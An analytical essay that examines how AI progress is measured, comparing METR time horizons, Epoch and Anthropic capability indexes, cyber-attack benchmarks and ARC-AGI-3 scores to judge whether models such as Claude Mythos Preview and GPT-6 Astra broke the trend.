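On METR's curve, Opus 4.5 succeeds less often on short tasks, and more often on very long ones, than the half-life model predicts. Neither end of the curve is well measured, but a constant failure rate can't produce this shape.

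METR's results for GPT-5 suggest why. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task in this range had a 50% chance of success on each run, all six runs of a task would end the same way for only about 3% of tasks. Tasks of similar length can evidently differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent.

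Such a mixture lowers the ratio even if each task follows Ord's model. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Overall, its 50% horizon is about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.18, the same as GPT-5's. A constant failure rate may therefore describe an agent's failures fairly well within one kind of work, even though a single half-life can't describe them across all kinds.

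Some evidence points the other way. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks of one to two hours but none of two to four hours. That drop is steeper than a half-life of 59 minutes predicts. However, the original suite had only 14 samples between one and four hours, so one or two different tasks could have changed the result. The small sample also weakens METR's estimate of 59 minutes, which is below the one-to-two-hour range where the model still solved most tasks.

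A user would care most about a 95% or 99% horizon. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. If 1% of short tasks are impossible as written, no agent can have a 99% horizon.

### Whose hours, and which tasks

Halving every task's human time would halve every agent's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, because the whole trend line would move down by the same distance on a log scale. Errors in the human times therefore matter much more to the claim that a model has a five-hour horizon than to the claim that horizons double every few months.

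In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed more. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and then gave up. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

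METR may also understate how fast horizons have grown. If it gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the harsher criticism that the people METR timed are a very small and biased sample of its own peers, working on contrived tasks. METR's own description partly supports the claim of bias, since most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But METR argues that its times are probably too long, because a newcomer to a project must learn things that a regular employee already knows. It compares a two-hour task with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. The first bias would make the times too short and the second would make them too long, and nobody has measured which is larger.

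METR largely concedes the complaint about the tasks, which are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. In January 2026, METR published a note in which one of the 2025 paper's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

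Time horizons have also grown rapidly on benchmarks other than METR's own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons of 50 to 200 minutes for science questions, maths contests and programming, doubling every two to six months. These tests also have answers that are easy to check.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports agents' estimated success rates on work that the company's researchers needed done. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By these estimates, OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, months after METR had put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more on METR's own task suite.

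Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI observes. He concludes that the charts badly mislead people about AI's current abilities and how fast they are growing.

He is right about the level, at least if we read the horizon as a forecast of performance at work. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because an OpenAI researcher's two-hour task might take one of METR's contractors much longer, but this difference alone could hardly explain a factor of 33.

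The growth rate is less clear. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's four percentages, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate it doubles every five months, which is within the range of METR's estimates. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough calculations, especially for the 80% horizon, which is much shorter than the shortest of these tasks. But the figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 show the same pattern, with occasional success on long tasks improving much faster than reliability.

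### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR released a new version of its chart, based on a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In the update's full title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as fast-improving and "harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities continued to grow exponentially but that models were weaker on tasks that required judgement.

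In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths, so agents may have improved fastest on the kind of task that filled METR's earlier suites. If so, adding longer programming tasks would let METR measure longer time horizons but would not remove this bias.

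## Claude Mythos Preview: was it a jump?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix security flaws in important software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. METR's tasks were too short to give more than a lower bound for the model's time horizon, so people debating whether it broke the trend have relied mostly on indexes that combine many benchmarks. Estimates of its lead range from about three weeks to seven months.

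### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI calculates it with the method of Ho and colleagues, who treat a benchmark score as a logistic function of the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. They estimate the abilities, the difficulties and the steepness of each benchmark's curve together, by finding the values that best reproduce the known scores.

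Ho and colleagues had scores for only 19% of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. From these they estimated 255 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those models would have had too few results to connect them to the rest.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test. As an invented example, suppose the two models took different tests, both with a steepness of 1.

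| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | no result |
| Model B | 88% | 12% |
| Model C | no result | 50% |

If we set the easy test's difficulty at 0, model A's ability is also 0, because it scores 50% on that test. Model B scores 88% on it, which puts B's ability at about 2. B scores 12% on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is about 2 units above B's ability, or about 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability is also about 4.

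The comparison between A and C depends entirely on B. If B's developer had trained it specifically for the hard test and raised its score there to 27%, the estimates of the test's difficulty and C's ability would both fall to 3, even though C's score hadn't changed. In a real fit, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one odd score matters much less, but the problem returns wherever only a few models link them.

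The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because no model has done well on them yet.

The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI has to fix the scale by convention. It evidently uses two models as fixed points, since its public table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 points and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error for either.

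### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), with Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, which is the weakness in the example above. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ones.

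Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index and only about 152.5 on Anthropic's, according to *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis that uses only public data. The scores differ because the two indexes use different scales. Adding the difference to every AECI score wouldn't reliably convert it to the public scale, because a point may also be worth more on one scale than on the other. A lead in months is easier to compare, provided that the gain and the yearly rate used to calculate it come from the same scale.

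Mythos Preview's position on the index is uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes the resulting error bars as "quite large".

### Five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier models

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. It conceded that the new model was the weaker of the two, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported. The system card for Opus 4.7 contains the simplest version of the claim that Mythos Preview was a jump. A straight line through eight Anthropic models, ending with Opus 4.6, rises by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line:

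5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead, which Anthropic considers within the normal variation.

In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had used a different measure, the slope ratio. It fitted one line to its earlier models and another to its recent ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model the second line started from. A single model can produce both figures, so they don't necessarily mean that progress had become two to four times as fast.

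The slope ratio depends on which earlier model we measure from. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line of 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview gained 8.1 points on it in 61 days: the 2.3 points that the line rose, plus the extra 5.8. That is a rate of 48 points a year and a slope ratio of 3.6. If Opus 4.5 was also on the line, the gain from that model is 10.8 points in 134 days, which is a rate of 29 points a year and a ratio of 2.2. Mythos Preview is five months ahead of the line in both cases. A second line through two or three models can't show whether growth has become faster or one model has jumped, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the change of slope will continue.

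### Why the slope mattered to Anthropic

One way for a model to reach Anthropic's capability tier for automated research is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress. Most of the slope ratio's range, 1.86 to 4.3, is above that threshold, so Anthropic had to explain why Mythos Preview did not belong in the tier.

Anthropic's main argument was that the gains came from human research, done without significant help from the models available at the time. It based this on interviews with the researchers involved and keeps the details secret, though it told external reviewers more. Anthropic also noted that the slope reflects what helped build Mythos Preview and so can't show how much the model itself will speed up later work. Employees estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that effect,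 because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

The older automated tests were no help because recent models had passed almost all of them. In one, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of 399 times. Opus 4.6 achieved 190 times with the standard harness, but had reached 427 times with an experimental one. Anthropic instead relied on its staff's experience that the model couldn't replace its researchers, especially senior ones, and said it was less confident in this judgement than it had been for any earlier model.

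### Whose trend?

All eight models on Anthropic's trend line are its own. Ramez Naam converted the AECI scores to the public scale and compared them with other companies' scores. According to Zvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Mythos Preview still broke Anthropic's trend in this comparison but did not represent an acceleration across the industry. Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead.

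Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt challenged whether this analysis was meaningful. Caution is justified because converting between the scales requires models that appear on both, and all of those models score lower than Mythos Preview. If the relation between the scales isn't a straight line, the error will be largest at the top, where Mythos Preview is.

*How good is Mythos?* provides a partial check by also estimating the public score without using the AECI. It runs the benchmark results from the system card through Epoch AI's published code.

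| Method | Estimated public ECI | Months ahead of the industry trend |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own choice of benchmarks | 160.35 | 1 (−1 to 3.7) |
| With SWE-bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, and a few additions | 161.5 | 2 (0.3 to 4.5) |
| Conversion from AECI | 161 | 1.6 (−1 to 4) |

The three estimates are close together, so the conversion was probably not far off. They are unofficial, and Epoch AI had not released a score for Mythos Preview when Todd looked into the same question in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

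The same estimates can show whether Anthropic's internal benchmarks created the jump. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.6, eight Anthropic models set a company record on the public index. A straight line through their scores rises 14.3 points a year and reaches 155.6 on 7 April 2026. The estimates for Mythos Preview are 4.7 to 5.9 points above that, which puts it four to five months ahead of the trend. This lead is nearly the same as Anthropic's own figure, so the internal benchmarks can't explain much of the jump.

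Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic's models had been behind. Opus 4.5 scored 3.1 points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier, and Opus 4.6 scored 1.2 points less than an OpenAI model released on the same day. On these figures, the industry trend stood at about 159 in early April, roughly three months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. About three of the four or five months that Mythos Preview gained therefore brought Anthropic level with the industry, and the rest put it ahead.

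Zvi thinks the new model should still be compared with earlier Claude models, because it will share the weaknesses that held down their scores. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude did worse on mathematics than their general scores predict, and better on software, though the gap in mathematics may be closing. This is a good reason to use Anthropic's own trend to forecast its next model, but not to tell the public that AI as a whole has sped up.

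Even the small lead over the industry depends on how the models are dated. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by when the public could use them, but has to date Mythos Preview by its announcement. A two-month delay would have erased the lead. However, Anthropic's staff were using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, though other companies also use their models internally before release.

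The jump over time may disappear once the model's scale is taken into account. Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, and Zvi notes that its output costs five times as much per token. He concludes that the model is about as good as one would expect from its size and date, and that the main news is that Anthropic had learned to train such a large model usefully. Without the models' sizes and the computing power used to train them, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether Mythos Preview is as good as its size and date would predict.

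### Cybersecurity: seven months or three weeks

The estimates disagree more on cybersecurity, the subject of Anthropic's boldest claims. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months. A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* pooled the cyber results available by then and put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. Its 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, while Epoch AI's interval for the model starts at three, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

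Part of the difference comes from testing different models under one name. Outside testers first had an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Epoch AI found very close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. Most of the outside results that *How good is Mythos?* could use seem to come from the early checkpoint, whereas the seven-month figure refers to the April version.

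The benchmarks had also changed. Much of the April version's lead in Epoch AI's index came from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which the earlier analysis did not include. That analysis relied heavily on CyberGym, in which models try to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, which was almost exactly on the trend line. The analysis calls this its strongest evidence against a large jump.

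CyberGym is good evidence only if a model can score well above 83%. Epoch AI suspects that no model can, because some descriptions are too vague and the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. With a ceiling of 100%, the logistic formula gives a tiny gap in ability between scores of 81.8% and 83.1%. The gap would be ten times as large if the real ceiling were 84%. Epoch AI assumed a ceiling of 95%, which hardly changes the result, but said that 95% was probably too high.

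The two analyses also combine the benchmarks differently. *How good is Mythos?* calculates how many months ahead the model is on each benchmark and takes the median. If a model is one month ahead on three benchmarks and twelve months ahead on two, the median is one month. This protects the estimate from a single contaminated benchmark, but it hides a real jump on a minority of benchmarks. Epoch AI fits all the benchmarks together, so large gains on a few hard ones can raise the score, while those near their ceiling have less influence.

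Epoch AI's estimate is more convincing for the version that Anthropic's partners used, because it covers that version and includes tests hard enough to measure it. The estimate applies mainly to exploit development, which means turning a flaw into an attack. Few older models have been run on the newest tests, which is one reason to take the estimate's wide interval seriously.

Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser shows that such a gain can be narrow. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes and asked it to build an attack, with five attempts per group. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. But almost every success used the same two flaws, whichever group the model started from, so the 250 trials mostly repeat one finding. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models.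 Across both versions of the test, it used four different flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

It is less clear whether Mythos Preview is also much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, many of which used the model, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if more had been spent on running them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms.

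### The 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Each model had ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its attempts, and GPT-5.5 later finished two of its attempts.

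The best completion rate rose from 0% to 30%. Every earlier model had scored zero, so there is no trend from which to express the jump in months. The jump looks much smaller when measured by the average number of steps completed. *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos Preview slightly ahead of the trend on that measure, and notes that Opus 4.6 had reached step 28 in its best attempt.

Ten attempts each are also too few to separate the two models by completions. If both were equally likely to finish, and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos Preview's about 11% of the time. The difference between Mythos Preview's three completions and GPT-5.5's two could easily be due to chance.

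A simple calculation relates the average number of steps completed to the share of attempts finished. If an agent has the same chance of passing each step and stops at its first failure, a 95.3% chance per step means it averages 16 steps and finishes 22% of its attempts. With a 96.3% chance, it averages 18 steps and finishes 30%. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6 should have finished about twice, with about a 9% chance of never finishing. It finished none, so either it was a little unlucky or the later steps are harder than the early ones.

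The average is the better measure of progress, but the completions say more about the danger. An attack that stops at step 28 may achieve nothing, while an attacker whose agent finishes 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding within three independent attempts. (The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the chances against a well-protected company would be lower.)

AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview never finished it, and the April version finished it in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI had to leave this result out of its index, which uses the average number of steps completed, because AISI had published only the number of full completions.

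### Whether the gain lasted

With a lasting acceleration, each later Claude model would have scored further above the trend line through the eight earlier ones, whereas after a single jump the gap would have stayed about the same. The table compares the later models with that line, using Epoch AI's public scores and the unofficial estimates for Mythos Preview.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Public ECI | Old Anthropic line | Months ahead |
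|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 160.4–161.5 (estimate) | 155.6 | 4–5 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 156.0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 157.6 | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 158.1 | 3.7 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 159.9 | 1.5 |

Anthropic released Fable 5 on the same day as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Fable 5's lead is slightly smaller than Mythos Preview's, which fits a single jump better than a lasting acceleration. The next two Opus models stayed on the old trend line, so the jump did not immediately carry over to Opus, though Opus 5 was a little above the line. These scores typically have a margin of error of about three points, or two and a half months of progress, so better data could change the pattern.

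The gain in cybersecurity has also lasted. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a complete attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Opus 4.8, released seven weeks after Mythos Preview, succeeded in 16.6%. In a later system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 meets or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

For the industry, the larger change came in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the best public score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared how well several curves predicted data that had not been used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. The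 measures may not be independent, since training on problems with checkable answers could raise all of them.

The first reasoning models were also a bigger jump than Mythos Preview, relative to the industry trend at the time of each. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, while the best earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 130 in June. The trend of 6 points a year accounts for only 1.4 points of that gain, so o1-mini was about ten months ahead of the trend. Given the uncertainty in its score alone, the lead could be anywhere from three to thirteen months.

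The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the typical leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Mythos Preview probably led for 16 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5's score 13 months earlier. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, close to the rate since 2024. A forecast that started from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading model in March 2026, and added 14 points a year would have predicted 165.5 for Astra's release date without using any data on Mythos Preview.

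## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's ECI score was close to the trend, but progress looks far more sudden on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents play unfamiliar video games. The best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% on 3 September, when Astra set the record. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day in a different harness.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test measures how quickly an agent learns something new. The test has 135 games. The public can play 25, official scores for commercial models come from 55 harder private games, and the rest are for a competition.

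The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn it presses a key, undoes its last move or clicks on a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. The prompt contains an instruction to win but no description of what winning requires or what the keys do. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and can learn how they behave only by experimenting. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

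### Scoring against people

About ten members of the public tried each game once, at a test centre in San Francisco, and ARC Prize kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. As ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains, these players also set the baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and takes the median player. An agent's score for that level is

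level score = (h / a)²

where h is the median player's number of actions and a is the agent's. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%, at which point official runs stop. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. An agent that beats the baseline can earn slightly more than 100% on a level, up to a cap. (The text puts the cap at 115%, while the formula squares 1.15 and gives 132%.)

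The game's score is an average that gives level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes four levels of a five-level game, the length ARC Prize uses in its examples.

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
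| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.03 and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 27% despite completing four of the five levels. If it had matched the baseline on those four, it would have scored 67%, the most ARC Prize allows when the last of five levels is unfinished. The overall result is the average of the scores for all the games.

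ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people finished each game. On the public games, people finished the game in just 145 of 342 attempts (42%), and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90% is therefore probably wrong. The baseline for a late level is also based only on the players who completed it, sometimes just two.

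momom2, a forum user, objects that the metric is close to a binary one, which shows only whether an AI matches the best human. This overstates the problem, because the median player sets the baseline and slower agents get partial credit. But the metric does push all weak agents towards zero. If every game had six levels, an agent that completed only the introductory level in two games out of five, using twice the baseline's actions, would score about 0.5%.

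### Six months of scores

All these scores come from the private games and the official harness, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March, rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

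The April and May dates are the models' release dates. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that, at launch, ARC Prize compared agents with the second-best human player instead of the median one, and that the best score was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The change of baseline made almost no difference compared with what came later. Opus 5's figure may be slightly too low. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that ARC Prize had time to test the model only at High reasoning effort, one setting below the maximum used on its older tests.

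When Sol reached 7.8%, Alberto remarked that if the trend on the chart continued, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. Someone who took that July trend seriously would not have been completely surprised by the scores of Opus 5 and Astra.

### What Astra could remember

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It passes the model's visible reply to the next turn, so the model can leave notes for itself, but discards the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, as a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again before every action. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early discoveries unless it had copied them into later notes.

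The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing this record. For Astra, it kept the hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced long histories with summaries, which OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
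|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

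In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. If so, Astra's main difficulty there was remembering what it had already worked out.

### Whether the harness belongs to the agent

OpenAI defends the higher score by arguing that its models are trained to keep their reasoning and that customers use them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a test that removes the reasoning measures a system few people use. On this view, an agent is a model plus its harness, and 99.9% measures what the agent can do. The two settings were also not designed for ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet considers decisive, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge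 about the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize has good reason to be strict about custom harnesses. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16%. If the 99.95% is for the public games, it means little, because ARC Prize has released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

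The argument for using the lower score is that it allows a fairer comparison. Astra didn't change between its two runs, so the extra 37 points can't count as progress in the model. Only the Standard harness has scores going back to March, and ARC Prize treats them as comparable because every developer's model gets the same interface. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The claim that Sol beat Opus 5 also relies on scores from different sets of games. Sol's 38.3% came from the easier public games, where it had scored 13.3% in the official harness, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the private games.

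The higher score is more relevant to a customer choosing a model, while the lower score is better for measuring a jump. But even when every model uses the same harness, one trained to rely on its hidden reasoning loses more when the harness deletes it, so the Standard harness may have lowered the scores of OpenAI's models for months. Running the March models in the Provider Adapter would show how much of the rise remains when no model's reasoning is deleted. The nearest available comparison is Sol's 38.3% with both settings on, which it scored on easier games than the ones where Astra scored 99.9%. Astra's gain over Sol was therefore large in either kind of harness.

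OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, which is true with the Provider Adapter but not in the Standard harness, where there is still plenty of room to tell models apart. OpenAI's launch page quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

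### How much a steep test explains

A steep test could explain why scores jumped while the ECI rose steadily. A logistic curve through the Standard-harness scores of Opus 4.6 and Astra has a steepness of 0.49, which falls between those of the two invented tests in the first section. That steepness is not extreme, and the curve also predicts scores for the models between Opus 4.6 and Astra.

| Model | ECI | Predicted ARC-AGI-3 score | Actual score |
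|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 155.2 | used for the fit | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Opus 5 | 161.6 | 10% | 30.2% |
| Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15% | about 20% |
| Astra | 167 | used for the fit | 62.7% |

The predictions for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are close, so most of the rise could be ordinary progress on a test that happened to be at the right difficulty. (Fable 5's score is uncertain. The Decoder attributes a figure of around 20% for "Fable-class" models to ARC Prize, but Simon Willison noted in September that Fable 5 had no published result.)

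Opus 5 scored three times as high as predicted. On this curve, that is a difference of 2.6 ECI points, or about two months of progress, which is within the index's usual margin of three points. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% is harder to reconcile with the curve, since its stronger Pro version has an ECI score of 161.7, about the same as Opus 5's. General ability can hardly explain a gap that wide, though the Standard harness's treatment of hidden reasoning might explain some of it.

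Changing the harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort from 62.7% to 98.6%. On the same curve, that rise corresponds to roughly 7.6 ECI points, or six and a half months of progress. If a chart mixed the two harnesses without labelling them, the whole rise would appear to come from the model.

### Practice at this kind of game

Developers could also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and learn from the successes, millions of times. While taking ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. ARC Prize made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones to make such training less useful, but a model could still get better at exploring grid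 games in general. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen scored 12.58% on three hidden games, though it had far less general ability than a frontier model.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It also reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 tied with Fable 5, as their ECI scores would suggest, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of this type, though the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

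ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning, and the recordings of Astra support a real gain in skill. Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, listing the position of each object and the order of its next moves. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Its best run cost around $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt plus $5 for a win.

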